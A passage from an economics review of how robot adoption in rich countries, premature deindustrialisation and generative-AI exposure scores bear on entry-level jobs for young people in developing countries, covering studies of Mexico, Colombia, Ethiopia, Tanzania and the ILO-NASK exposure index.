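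Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler reached a milder conclusion in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, using customs records for Mexican towns between 2004 and 2014. They found that one more robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase in those years, would cut the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. They found no effect on wage employment, or on manufacturing employment overall. Manufacturing jobs fell in areas that specialised in tasks that robots can do, but other areas made up for the loss.

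The two studies' results may differ partly because they describe areas differently. Faber classifies areas by the industries they had in 1990, before robots mattered, and follows them for 25 years. Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler use figures from 2000 and 2004, by which time some towns may already have lost work to American robots. They also assume that robots do different things in rich and poor countries, which Faber does not. Both studies find that exports fell, but they disagree about whether the people who lost export jobs, or never got them, found other wage work nearby.

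### Colombia and Brazil

*U.S. Robots and Their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) used Colombian social security records from 2011 to 2016, which link workers to their employers, and found that American robots reduced both employment and earnings in Colombia. The records include only formal jobs, so a worker who disappears from them may be unemployed or working informally, for example as a street vendor.

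Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo's *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (2025) followed workers for longer and found that those in the most exposed industries earned less in total between 2009 and 2016 than others. Workers who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided the losses, while those who changed industry or moved to another place lost the most. Industry experience, which newcomers lack, therefore seems to protect workers. Workers in exposed industries also stayed in their jobs longer, which would leave fewer vacancies for young people, as happened in German factories.

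Stemmler (2019) applied a similar method to Brazil. According to Faber's summary, foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment there because Brazil exported fewer finished goods. Brazil's exposed workers may thus have lost jobs to robots both at home and abroad.

### How trade can grow while some towns lose jobs

Studies of whole countries often have less alarming results. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018) compared trade between rich and poor countries across many industries and found that when rich countries installed more robots, their imports from developing countries rose on average, and their exports to those countries rose even more. Both these findings and the evidence from Mexican and Brazilian towns can be true, although they seem to conflict.

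Imagine a European carmaker that buys 400 dollars' worth of parts for each car from a developing country. Brackets from one town cost 100 dollars, and wiring and seat covers from other towns cost 300. The carmaker then installs robots that make half the brackets. The robots also make its cars cheaper, and output rises from 1,000 cars to 1,200:

| Imported parts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
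| Brackets | 100,000 dollars | 60,000 dollars | −40% |
| Wiring and seat covers | 300,000 dollars | 360,000 dollars | +20% |
| Total | 400,000 dollars | 420,000 dollars | +5% |

A study of trade finds that robots increased imports. A study of local jobs compares the town that makes brackets with other towns and finds that robots destroyed jobs there, but it cannot detect gains that all the towns share. The dollar value of sales is also a poor guide to employment, because the other suppliers can sell 20 per cent more wiring without hiring anyone if they automate.

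The United States seems to be an exception to the wider pattern, which matters because the Mexican and Colombian studies are about American robots. Faber notes that Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found no rise in American imports from developing countries when they looked at the United States alone. He also cites two less favourable cross-country studies. Krenz, Prettner and Strulik found that industries with more robots brought more production home, and Carbonero, Ernst and Weber found that robots in rich countries reduced offshoring and eliminated many jobs in emerging economies. Economists therefore disagree about the total effect on developing countries, but the studies of individual places consistently find that places doing work robots can do are worse off.

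### Countries with too few robots to study

Arias and colleagues' book reviews estimates of how robots used within a country affected employment there, covering five developing countries: Argentina, Brazil, China, Indonesia and Mexico. Their own work adds Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam. None of these nine countries is in Sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, where half of the 1.2 billion young people will reach working age. Their chart of robot growth in about fifty countries since 1993 includes only Egypt and South Africa from Africa, and only India from South Asia.

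This is partly because there is very little to measure. Brazil had about 200 robots in 2004. If each had replaced six workers, as in the United States, 1,200 jobs would have been lost, too few for a household survey to detect in a country of that size. Arias and colleagues name Cambodia and Myanmar as poor countries where robots could technically do many factory jobs, but wages there are so low that firms gain little by automating. In Laos, Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste, most people do farm or service work that robots cannot easily do.

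Robots abroad could still reduce employment in such countries. The evidence so far comes from Latin American countries that trade heavily with the United States, and in Mexico the export losses were in electronics and cars. Clothing factories everywhere use few robots, so today's robots in rich countries pose little threat to garment workers in Bangladesh or Ethiopia. A country that hopes to move from clothing into electronics assembly would face competition from automated factories abroad much sooner.

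## Can manufacturing still employ the next generation?

In much of Africa and Latin America, manufacturing's share of jobs began to fall before local factories had many robots. Economists call this premature deindustrialisation because the decline started at much lower incomes than in today's rich countries. The best-known evidence comes from *Premature deindustrialization* (Rodrik 2015), a study of 42 countries. Research using newer data finds that manufacturing work has grown again in parts of Africa and Asia, but much of the African growth is in tiny workshops.

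### What made factories different

Rodrik gives three reasons why factories did so much for poor countries. Unlike mines and banks, which also produce a lot per worker, they hired many people with little schooling. They could also sell abroad, so they could keep hiring even if local people were too poor to buy their products. Factories in poor countries also tended to catch up with those in rich ones, because they could copy methods that already worked elsewhere.

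A young person who left a family farm for a factory usually produced much more than before, without needing a diploma. Most of the countries whose economies grew by at least 4.5 per cent a year for three decades, such as South Korea and Taiwan, industrialised quickly. The exceptions were a few small countries rich in natural resources. An economy growing at 4.5 per cent a year doubles in 16 years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent, which is about the growth rate of rich countries.

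### A lower peak that comes sooner

As a country gets richer, manufacturing's share of jobs first rises and then falls, so a graph of the share against income looks like a hump. Rodrik tested whether the hump has moved, using data that run from around 1950 to the early 2010s. In simplified form, his equation is:

share of jobs in manufacturing = country's usual level + b × ln(income) − c × ln(income)² + population terms + decade effect

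The country's usual level accounts for lasting features such as geography. The two income terms produce the hump, which peaks where ln(income) equals b ÷ 2c. The decade effect, which is the change that income and population do not explain, was 11.7 percentage points lower after 2000 than in the 1950s. A country with the same income and population would thus have had about 12 fewer factory workers per hundred workers than fifty years earlier.

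Rodrik then dropped the decade effects and let b and c differ before and after 1990, which gives two humps:

| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of jobs in manufacturing | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per head at that point (1990 dollars, adjusted for local prices) | 11,048 | 4,273 |

The peak in manufacturing's share of jobs is only slightly lower, but it comes at less than half the income. Individual countries differ even more, with the share peaking at an income of about 14,000 dollars in Britain, Sweden and Italy, and at about 700 dollars in India and many African countries. According to a World Bank blog post republished by the World Economic Forum (2015), the income at which deindustrialisation starts fell from 34,000 dollars in 1970 to about 9,000 in 2010.

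After adjusting for income and population, manufacturing's share of employment was 13 percentage points lower in Latin America after 2000 than in the 1950s, but had hardly changed in Asia. Countries that mainly exported manufactured goods lost fewer factory jobs than others. In Rodrik's data on 40 mostly rich countries from 1995 to 2009, almost all the decline was among low-skilled workers.

### Why better factories at home were not the cause

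In rich countries, much of the decline came from rising productivity, because lower prices did not raise sales enough to make up for the labour that factories saved. Rodrik argues that this cannot explain the decline in a small developing country, which sells at prices set by the world market. If its factories become more productive, they can sell more without pushing the price down. In his model, manufacturing's share of jobs in such a country rises when this sum is positive and falls when it is negative:

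change in the relative price of manufactured goods + productivity growth in manufacturing − productivity growth in the rest of the economy

Suppose productivity grows by 4 per cent a year in a country's factories and by 1 per cent elsewhere, a gap of 3 percentage points. If the relative price of manufactured goods falls by 2 per cent a year, which is less than the gap, manufacturing's share of jobs grows. If the price falls by 5 per cent a year, the share shrinks, even though the country's factories are improving as fast as before.

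Prices of manufactured goods fell, partly because of technical progress in rich countries and partly because of China's rise as an exporter. Many Latin American and African governments also opened their markets in the 1980s and 1990s, exposing factories that tariffs had protected. Rodrik therefore thinks trade mattered more than technological change within developing countries, though he does not claim to have proved this. In his account, automation abroad can still hurt a poor country's factories by lowering the prices they can charge.

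### Growing factories that hardly hire

Ethiopia and Tanzania seemed well placed to industrialise. Both economies grew quickly, wages were low and both governments made industry central to their plans. Diao, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle*, followed manufacturing firms with at least ten workers in Tanzania from 2008 to 2016 and in Ethiopia from 1996 to 2017. For Ethiopia they also had surveys of smaller workshops with powered machinery. Growth per year was roughly:

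| Firms | Output per worker | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 50 or more workers | 7% | little growth |
| Tanzania, 10 to 49 workers | none | 8.6% |
| Ethiopia, 50 or more workers | 6% | 3.5% |
| Ethiopia, 10 to 49 workers | 6% | 6.3% |
| Ethiopia, fewer than 10 workers | none | 17% |

In Tanzania, the larger firms became much more productive but hired few people, while small firms hired without becoming more productive. Ethiopia shows the same pattern only if the smallest workshops are included, and the estimates for those workshops are very imprecise. By contrast, during the periods of rapid growth in Taiwan and Viet Nam, most of the new manufacturing jobs were in firms with at least ten workers.

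The smallest firms had about three permanent workers on average. In Ethiopia, each worker added about 1,200 dollars a year to the value of the materials, compared with roughly 10,000 dollars in the larger firms. In Tanzania, the figures were about 700 and 20,000 dollars. A firm that has so few workers and earns so little from each cannot pay a young person a factory wage or offer a supervisor's job to work towards.

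### Is imported machinery to blame?

Diao and colleagues doubt the usual explanations. High wages are an unlikely obstacle, because pay makes up only 11 to 13 per cent of firms' value added in the two countries, against nearly 40 per cent in the Czech Republic. Cutting pay by a quarter would save a typical firm only about 3 per cent of its value added. A bad business climate should discourage people from starting firms, but new firms appeared at least as often as in Viet Nam. Corruption might hold larger firms back, but it would be odd for it to stop them hiring without also slowing their productivity growth.

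Their own explanation is that modern machinery is designed for rich countries, where labour is expensive, and that firms in poor countries must use it anyway to compete. Imagine a soap factory that relies heavily on manual labour and sells at a world price of 10 dollars a box. It can make 100,000 boxes before the cost of an extra box reaches 10 dollars. Then foreign firms install better machines and the world price falls to 7 dollars. Making soap by hand costs at least 8 dollars a box, so the factory must buy the machines or close. With the machines, the first boxes cost 5 dollars each. But engineers, reliable power and credit are scarce, so the cost of an extra box climbs quickly and reaches 7 dollars at 60,000 boxes. If each box now takes half as much labour, the factory needs only 30 per cent of its former workers.

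Low wages protect jobs only while the old production method can still compete, as it can in small workshops that sell locally. That would explain why such workshops have kept hiring.

Across the whole economy, workers in Ethiopia and Tanzania have between 4 and 11 per cent as much capital (machinery, buildings and equipment) as Czech workers. In manufacturing firms with at least ten workers, the figure is 20 per cent in Ethiopia and 43 per cent in Tanzania. Among large firms, the tenth with the most capital per worker have 81 per cent of the Czech level in Ethiopia and 242 per cent in Tanzania. Exporters use about as much capital per worker as other firms, although low wages should give them an advantage in labour-intensive goods. Large firms that started after 2010 use more capital per worker than older ones.

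Some of this may reflect what the firms make rather than how they make it. The largest industries in both countries are food and drink, and plastics, glass and similar materials, and many of these products need expensive plants in any country. In textiles and clothing, the two countries employ more people than Viet Nam in spinning and weaving, which use a lot of machinery, and fewer in sewing.

The direct link between capital and hiring is also weak. When capital per worker in an industry doubles, a large firm in that industry employs about 5 per cent fewer people in Ethiopia and 4 per cent fewer in Tanzania. (The article describes a much stronger effect, but that is a misreading of its estimates, which are in logarithms.) The fall is about 19 per cent in Viet Nam, where formal factory employment grew fastest.

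Employment also rose more with sales in Viet Nam than in Ethiopia or Tanzania. When an industry's sales doubled in Viet Nam, large firms employed about 25 per cent more people, enough to offset the effect of doubling capital per worker. In Ethiopia and Tanzania, the estimated effect of sales on large firms' employment was close to zero. This fits the argument that scarce skills, power and credit stop African factories from expanding, and suggests that the machines themselves are less to blame. These are correlations, and growing demand may have led Vietnamese firms both to buy machines and to hire people.

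### The case for a revival

Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021), in *A manufacturing renaissance?*, are more hopeful. They compiled employment figures for 51 countries from 1990 to 2018, mostly from censuses, so as to include informal workers. The average share of jobs in manufacturing was:

| Region | 1990 | 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing Asia | 10.0% | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
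| Latin America | 14.1% | 11.0% | 10.3% |

In a regression like Rodrik's, they also found that manufacturing's share of jobs in Sub-Saharan Africa, excluding Mauritius, was 1.9 percentage points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s, after controlling for income and population. Rodrik had found a fall of 3.5 points between the 1960s and the years after 2000, so by this estimate the region had recovered more than half of its loss.

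Both African results depend heavily on which countries are included. Mauritius industrialised early through exports and later lost many of its factory jobs. If it is included, the fall Rodrik found and the rise Kruse and colleagues found both become too small to distinguish from no change. Kruse and colleagues also find no rise when they use only the countries in Rodrik's data. *Are we witnessing a manufacturing renaissance in Africa?*, a short article on the same research, attributes the African trend to Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique and Senegal. Only Kenya and Senegal were in Rodrik's data. The averages give every country equal weight, so Lesotho counts as much as Nigeria.

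The underlying figures are uncertain too. In Ethiopia, labour force surveys show manufacturing employment growing by 2.7 per cent a year between 2005 and 2013, more slowly than total employment, which grew by 3.8 per cent. Surveys of small workshops show growth of 14.6 per cent a year over almost the same period. Manufacturing's share of jobs therefore either fell, or rose steeply, depending on the source. Censuses of larger factories show growth of 15.3 per cent a year between 2010 and 2015, far above the long-run average that Diao and colleagues calculated, so larger firms may have begun hiring faster towards the end of the period.

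The two groups of researchers agree on what kind of African jobs were growing. Kruse and colleagues find that small, unregistered firms did most of the hiring and sold mainly to local customers. Productivity in African manufacturing grew by only 0.1 per cent a year in the 2010s, and manufacturing's share of the region's output fell. Kruse and colleagues disagree with Rodrik mainly about how to interpret this. They cite the economist Arthur Lewis, who thought that small workshops were a normal early stage of development and met real demand. That may be right where workshops adopt better tools and grow. Diao and colleagues did not study how often small firms become large ones, so it is still unclear whether this applies to Ethiopia and Tanzania.

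The evidence for a manufacturing revival is stronger in Asia. Kruse and colleagues estimate that manufacturing provides about 20 per cent of jobs in China, and Viet Nam had almost reached that share by 2018. Manufacturing's share of jobs also grew in Bangladesh from 2000 onwards. Bangladesh and Viet Nam were still much poorer than Britain or Sweden had been at their manufacturing peaks. Factories could therefore still employ people on a large scale after 1990, at least in countries that won export orders.

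### What clothing factories can automate

Clothing manufacturing is the best test of whether factories can still hire beginners, because it needs little capital per worker. Making clothes involves several tasks, and machines are much better at some than others.

Spinning and weaving are easy to mechanise because the yarn is continuous and the machine keeps it under tension, so it stays in place. Cutting is also fairly easy. Software arranges the pieces to waste little cloth, and a computer-guided blade cuts many flat layers at once.

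Sewing is harder to automate because cloth does not keep its shape. If a robot picks up a car door by one edge, the whole door moves predictably, but a sleeve picked up the same way droops, folds or clings to the piece below. The two edges of a seam may also curve differently, and one fabric stretches more than another. A sewing-machine operator feels the cloth shift and corrects it with her fingertips several times a second.

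Engineers partly avoid the problem by holding the cloth still. A frame can clamp a shirt front flat while a machine sews on a pocket, and other machines attach buttons or trim loose threads. If a shirt takes 20 minutes of work and such machines save three of them, the factory needs 15 per cent less labour per shirt and must sell about 18 per cent more shirts to keep all its workers. Some of the work saved is done by helpers who trim threads and carry bundles. They are often the newest people on the line, so beginners may lose openings even if experienced operators keep their jobs.

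Evidence from clothing exporters suggests that machines have changed factory work but not eliminated it. Diao and colleagues report that capital per worker has risen rapidly in Bangladesh's clothing industry as machines have begun to replace low-skilled workers. In Viet Nam, large foreign clothing firms that arrived after 2014 used four to five times as much capital per worker as those that came earlier. Yet between 2010 and 2017, clothing was still much more labour-intensive than textiles in Viet Nam, Ethiopia and Tanzania.

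It has probably become harder for other countries to follow Bangladesh. A new factory has to match the price and quality of Vietnamese plants that have far better equipment, and Diao and colleagues conclude that plentiful cheap labour is no longer enough even in clothing. Ethiopia has built industrial parks to attract foreign manufacturers. Diao and colleagues' main data miss many of the firms in these parks, but adding the parks' 2019 workforce barely changed their estimates of employment growth. Clothing jobs are also not always secure. Diao and colleagues cite Asian Development Bank research from 2016 which found that more than 90 per cent of workers in Bangladesh's textile and clothing industry were in informal employment.

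### Can services take over?

Even successful industrialisation would leave most young people in other work. Sub-Saharan Africa needs 168 million extra jobs by 2035. If manufacturing kept its 8.4 per cent share of employment there, it would supply 14 million of them. It would supply 23 million at developing Asia's share and 32 million, less than a fifth of the total, at the peak share that Rodrik estimates for the years since 1990.

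Services will have to employ many of the rest, but Rodrik doubts that they can raise incomes as factories did. Software and finance can sell abroad and become steadily more productive, but they mostly hire educated people. Shops, hairdressers and motorcycle taxis can employ almost anyone, but they sell to people nearby, so they cannot grow much faster than local incomes. Rodrik reports that workers in Africa and Latin America have been moving into such low-productivity services, and that this has held back growth. He thinks poor countries can still grow moderately by improving schools and institutions, but doubts that this would let them catch up with rich ones.

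Chrimes and colleagues at the World Bank are more optimistic. They list five industries that could create jobs on a large scale: infrastructure, farming and food processing, health care, tourism and manufacturing. They argue that these industries tend to need many workers and may be less exposed to automation than others, but accept that trade tensions could make it harder to grow by exporting goods.

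Tourism weakens Rodrik's argument somewhat, because it earns money from foreigners and hires people with little schooling. But productivity has less room to grow than in a factory, since a hotel cleaner can prepare only slightly more rooms a day than a generation ago. Clinics and building sites can also employ many beginners, but only if governments or households can pay for the work. The African workshops that Kruse and colleagues describe are classed as manufacturing, but they too depend on local customers, as hairdressers do.

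Call centres and back offices probably come closest to replacing factories. They sell to foreign clients, train young people on the job and can become more productive with better software. But they usually need applicants who write and speak a foreign language well, which excludes most school-leavers in poor countries. Their work also consists largely of text and speech, which generative AI can now produce.

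## Which entry-level jobs can generative AI do?

Generative AI is good at much of the work that offices give to beginners, such as entering records, answering routine queries and drafting standard letters. It has little direct use in harvesting maize or sewing clothes. Economists try to measure this difference with exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could technically do the tasks in a job or help a person do them. A high score does not mean that employers have adopted AI or that workers have lost jobs.

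By these scores, clerical jobs are the entry-level jobs that AI could do most easily. Shop assistants and drivers have some exposure, and farm workers have almost none. Developing countries have few clerks and many farmers, so AI could replace a much smaller share of workers there than in rich countries. But the exposed jobs are among the best that a young person in a developing country can get.

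### How the ILO and NASK score a job

Many recent figures for developing countries rely on an index that the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, published in 2025. According to *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), the index is based on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official classification of occupations, which matches the international one. To score the tasks, its developers combined a survey of 1,640 workers in all the main occupational groups with expert checks and scoring by an AI model. Each score is a judgement about whether generative AI could do the task, not the result of a test.

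The index then uses two numbers for each occupation: the mean of its task scores and their spread, or standard deviation. These invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how the two numbers separate a shop assistant from a data-entry clerk:

| Shop assistant's task | Score | Data-entry clerk's task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder stock | 0.7 | Copy figures from forms | 0.8 |
| Answer questions about goods | 0.5 | Check entries for errors | 0.7 |
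| Take payment | 0.4 | File records | 0.7 |
| Stack shelves | 0.1 | Draft standard letters | 0.7 |
| Wrap purchases | 0.1 | Sort incoming documents | 0.6 |
| **Mean** | **0.36** | **Mean** | **0.70** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.23** | **Standard deviation** | **0.06** |

Software could help the shop assistant with stock and customers, but someone still has to stack the shelves. Software could do almost all of the clerk's work. The index therefore has four levels of exposure, called gradients. Gradient 1 contains occupations with low mean exposure and a wide spread across tasks, and gradient 4 those with high mean exposure and a narrow spread. Two lower categories cover occupations with minimal exposure or none.

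Most of the exposed sales work is in gradient 1, along with drivers and handicraft workers. Gradient 4 consists mainly of clerical jobs and some highly digital ones, such as insurance agents. Gmyrek and colleagues interpret gradients 1 and 2 as jobs in which AI is more likely to help the worker (augmentation), and gradients 3 and 4 as jobs at risk of automation. To support using both the average and the spread of task scores, they cite American research by Hampole and colleagues, which found that demand for workers fell where the average exposure of their tasks was higher and rose where the scores were more widely spread.

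### How many jobs are exposed

Gmyrek and colleagues applied the index to 135 countries, which together have two-thirds of the world's workers. They had surveys of individual workers for 50 of them. For the others, they used broader employment figures and filled in the detail from similar countries. If a country reported only its number of sales workers, for example, they gave those workers the average score of sales workers in a similar country.

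About 32 per cent of jobs in high-income countries fall into one of the four gradients, compared with about 15 per cent in low-income countries. Most of the difference comes from gradients 3 and 4. In high-income countries, 17 per cent of women and 11 per cent of men have jobs at risk of automation. In low-income countries the share is below 3 per cent for both. Jobs that AI could augment are spread more evenly across countries, because every country has shop workers and drivers.

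The World Bank (2026) estimates that 4.5 per cent of jobs across all developing countries, not only the poorest, are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. AI could make a further 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries more productive, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries. These estimates agree with Gmyrek and colleagues' results, but they also use the ILO and NASK index, so they are not independent confirmation.

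The ILO has a separate estimate for workers aged 15 to 29, which Altiorem reports. Worldwide, 6.1 per cent of their jobs are in the categories where AI is most likely to replace people. The figures look very different side by side:

| Estimate | Jobs counted | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek and colleagues | All four gradients | 15% (low-income only) | 32% |
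| ILO's global model, 2025 | All four gradients | 11% (low-income only) | 34% |
| World Bank | At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| World Bank | Could gain productivity | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| ILO, workers aged 15 to 29 | Most exposed to replacement | 0.9% (low-income only) | 14.3% |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation arises because the estimates count different things. Gmyrek and colleagues place fewer than 3 per cent of jobs in poor countries in gradients 3 and 4, the jobs that AI might eliminate, so treating their 15 per cent as the share of such jobs overstates their estimate at least fivefold.

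The choice of countries matters almost as much. Developing countries include both Brazil, which has banks and call centres in every large city, and Niger, where most people farm. Gmyrek and colleagues also had no data for China, and the upper-middle-income countries they cover have less than a third of that group's workers. Even with the same index and the same income group, the ILO's model gives 11 per cent for low-income countries, while Gmyrek and colleagues' model gives 15 per cent. The difference probably arises because they include different countries and fill gaps in the data differently, and it shows how uncertain the figures for the poorest countries are.

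Older figures for Latin America are based on an earlier version of the index, which labelled many occupations a "big unknown" because their tasks were so mixed. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), generative AI could influence 26 to 38 per cent of jobs in the region, but only 2 to 5 per cent were at serious risk of automation. López-Calva, Rodríguez-Castelán and Winkler (2025), in *Artificial intelligence is transforming middle-class jobs. Can it also help the poor?*, say that 7 to 14 per cent of workers could benefit. Much of the remainder was probably in the "big unknown" category, so the 38 per cent figure included many jobs whose future the researchers had not tried to classify.

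Other researchers measure exposure differently. One group compares what AI applications can do with the abilities a job requires, and another asks whether a language model would let a worker do a task equally well in less than half the time. The indices still rank occupations in a fairly similar order. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a review of twelve studies whose scores varied widely, but the studies that covered generative AI all found clerical, professional and managerial work most exposed. Frey and Osborne's older forecasts put more emphasis on manual and low-paid work.

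### Who has the internet

A shop assistant without internet access cannot use an AI system to manage stock. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore split the exposed jobs in about 50 countries by whether the worker had internet access. They used survey answers for 32 countries. For the others, they predicted access from each worker's age, sex, schooling and job, and from national figures such as electricity supply. These predictions were right in 83 per cent of the cases they could check.

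Shop assistants make up a similar share of workers in Poland (6.7 per cent) and Guinea-Bissau (5.1 per cent), but few of those in Guinea-Bissau could benefit from AI because only 4.3 per cent are online, compared with nearly all in Poland. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of the people in them have internet access, so just 1.2 per cent of workers have both an exposed job and the means to use AI in it.

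Across the countries studied, 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs in gradients 1 and 2, or 15 per cent, belong to workers without internet access. The share is this low partly because many of the 441.8 million jobs are in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online. Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap is larger, because they lack good data for many of the poorest countries.

Workers whose jobs AI could automate are much more likely to be online. In low-income countries, 13.2 per cent of graduates have such jobs, and 72 per cent of those graduates have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that AI may disrupt poor countries before it benefits them. They call this "no buffer, big bottlenecks" because poor internet connections delay the gains but do little to protect clerks.

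The conclusion is plausible, though the data support it only indirectly. The Latin American and West African surveys record whether a household has internet access, and the OECD's survey covers people's use of devices outside work. An employer whose office is online can replace a clerk who has no internet at home, so her home access is useful mainly as a clue that her office already uses computers. Personal access matters more directly for the shop assistant, who may have to use her own phone.

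### Young workers and the risk of automation

In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4 per cent of workers aged 16 to 35 are in jobs at risk of automation, compared with 4.3 per cent of those aged 56 to 65. Age itself explains only part of this gap. Younger people in these countries have had more schooling, and people with more schooling are more likely to work in offices.

Gmyrek and colleagues' statistical model of 1.38 million workers in countries at all income levels supports this explanation. Among workers of the same sex, schooling, industry and type of area (urban or rural), the odds of having an automatable job, rather than one with little or no exposure, are only about 19 per cent lower at ages 56 to 65 than at ages 16 to 25. The odds are highest at ages 26 to 35, about 18 per cent above those of the youngest group. Women's odds are more than twice men's, and schooling matters far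 more than either age or sex. The young people with most to lose are therefore graduates and others with a good education, often in their late twenties, while boys who left school at 14 are unlikely ever to have had an office job that AI could take.

In an ILO illustration, if a tenth of the highly exposed jobs disappeared, 5.6 million young workers would become unemployed, change jobs or leave the labour force, "largely in high-income countries", according to the passage quoted in HCAMag's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption*. That location is hard to reconcile with the ILO's own percentages. The illustration implies that young workers hold 56 million such jobs. In high-income countries, 14.3 per cent of young workers hold one, so those countries would need about 196 million workers under 30 to account for half the total. They almost certainly have far fewer, because only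 about 1.4 billion people of all ages live there and many of those under 30 are students. Most of the exposed young workers therefore probably live in developing countries, nearly all of them in middle-income ones.

### Correcting for what people do at work

Like the older American scores, the index gives each occupation the same score everywhere. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) instead develops scores that vary by country. Gmyrek and colleagues do something similar, using surveys of workers' tasks in 46 countries that Lewandowski and colleagues had used to study routine work.

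They first measure how much each occupation in each country involves computer use, routine manual tasks, non-routine analytical tasks and dealing with people. They then find the average relationship between these four measures and the exposure score across all countries, and replace each occupation's original score with the one this relationship predicts from its tasks.

A simplified version, with invented numbers and without the measure for dealing with people, shows why poor countries' scores fall:

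predicted exposure = 0.30 + 0.10 × computer use + 0.05 × analytical tasks − 0.05 × routine manual tasks

Each measure is 0 for the average American worker. A Polish clerk who scored 1.0 for computer use, 0.2 for analytical tasks and −0.6 for routine manual tasks would have a predicted exposure of 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.44. A Ghanaian clerk who often worked on paper and carried files between offices, and who scored −0.5, −0.6 and 0.4 on the same measures, would have a predicted exposure of 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.20. The original index would have given both clerks the same score.

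After the correction, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall well down the country ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that the standard scores overstate the effect of generative AI in poor countries. They did not regroup the corrected occupations into gradients, so there is no corrected version of the 15 per cent figure.

The correction is also less precise than it looks. In the World Bank's surveys of towns in poorer countries, 38 per cent of workers on average did not answer the questions about reading at work. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore predict those workers' tasks from their answers about computers, so the result for poor countries depends heavily on who used a computer. The surveys date from 2012 to 2016, and many offices have probably bought computers since. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that the surveys' descriptions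 of tasks may be out of date.

A low score for computer use may mean that AI cannot do a worker's tasks, as with a clerk who spends the day carrying files. Or it may mean only that the office has not yet put its records into a form that software can read. The worker's job is then safe until the office digitises, which could happen quickly.

The correction may also reduce the expected benefits more than the risks. Gmyrek and colleagues describe nonroutine analytical tasks as the main ones AI can help people with, and workers in poor countries do fewer of them. Consistent with this, *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which scores tasks separately for 124 countries, finds that countries with more informal work have lower exposure overall, but that AI could replace the worker and not help them in a larger share of their exposed tasks.

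### Why a small share of jobs can matter

Nearly nine in ten young workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are informal, so little more than 100 in every thousand have formal jobs. If 0.9 per cent of young workers in low-income countries, or nine in every thousand, are highly exposed, and all nine have formal jobs, AI could do almost a tenth of the formal jobs that young people have. For a school-leaver hoping for an office job, that share is more worrying than the 0.9 per cent.

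The exposed jobs are also concentrated among better-off families. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households have jobs exposed to generative AI, compared with 6 per cent in the poorest fifth. Gmyrek and colleagues compared occupations by household income in 16 Latin American and African countries and found that the more exposed occupations were mostly above the median income. In Latin America, according to López-Calva and colleagues, the jobs most at risk are in banking, the public sector and customer support, and women and young people hold a disproportionate share of them.

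Gmyrek and colleagues are more worried about clerical jobs that do not yet exist in poor countries. As today's rich countries developed, clerical work gave many women their first paid job and young people a way into better careers. If software does this work from the start, poor countries may never have many such jobs. The researchers call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation.

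The comparison is reasonable, because office work was growing. Maloney and Molina's census figures show a small rise in clerks' share of employment in developing countries. The World Bank also finds that the industries most exposed to AI increased their share of employment there between 2012 and 2023. If growing firms now hired fewer clerks, national statistics would show only slow growth in clerical employment.

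But the bypass remains a prediction. Cheaper office work might lead firms and governments to do more of it. A land registry with years of unprocessed claims could use software to clear them faster and still need staff to visit plots and settle disputes. Clerical work was also never open to everyone, since it required literacy and usually secondary schooling. Losing it would mainly harm a small educated group in low-income countries, but it would harm more people in middle-income countries, where far more young people finish secondary school.

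### What exposure scores leave out

Each score describes a whole occupation, although beginners and senior staff often do different tasks. A trainee accountant may spend her day matching invoices to payments while her manager advises clients. The index gives them the same score, which is probably too low for the trainee and too high for the manager. For the same reason, the index is of little use for predicting whether AI would make a firm stop hiring trainees while keeping its accountants.

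Jobs also change as employers adapt. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job advertisements, finds that advertised work has become less exposed to AI in the occupations that started with high exposure. Junior posts changed the most. Employers may have stopped asking beginners to do tasks that software now does. A fixed exposure score would still rate the remaining posts as highly exposed. Scores also leave out any new tasks that AI creates.

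The line between helping and replacing workers is also less clear than the gradients suggest. If software does a third of the work of three shop assistants and sales stay the same, the owner needs only two of them, even though the index counts all three jobs as ones that AI could help with.

Finally, workers in jobs with high scores do not necessarily use the technology. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that workers in more exposed occupations are much more likely to use generative AI. But the share of workers who use it ranges from under 3 per cent to about a quarter across 35 countries. Exposure more often leads to use where workers have higher education and a say in how their workplace runs.

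Scores that take local conditions into account do somewhat better. *Global Automation Atlas* tested its national scores on European countries left out when building its prediction model. In 19 of 23 countries, adding these scores improved predictions of how many firms use AI. There is less evidence for low-income countries, where the scores need the most correction.

### If AI spreads to manual work

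The low figures for poor countries depend on AI remaining weak at physical work. The World Bank has calculated how exposure might grow by 2035 if AI improves at such work. It ranks occupations by their current exposure and assumes that a fixed percentage of those still unexposed become exposed each year. About 21 per cent of jobs in developing countries are exposed now.

| Assumption up to 2035 | Share of jobs exposed in developing countries |
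|---|---|
| 2.5% of unexposed occupations become exposed each year | 25% |
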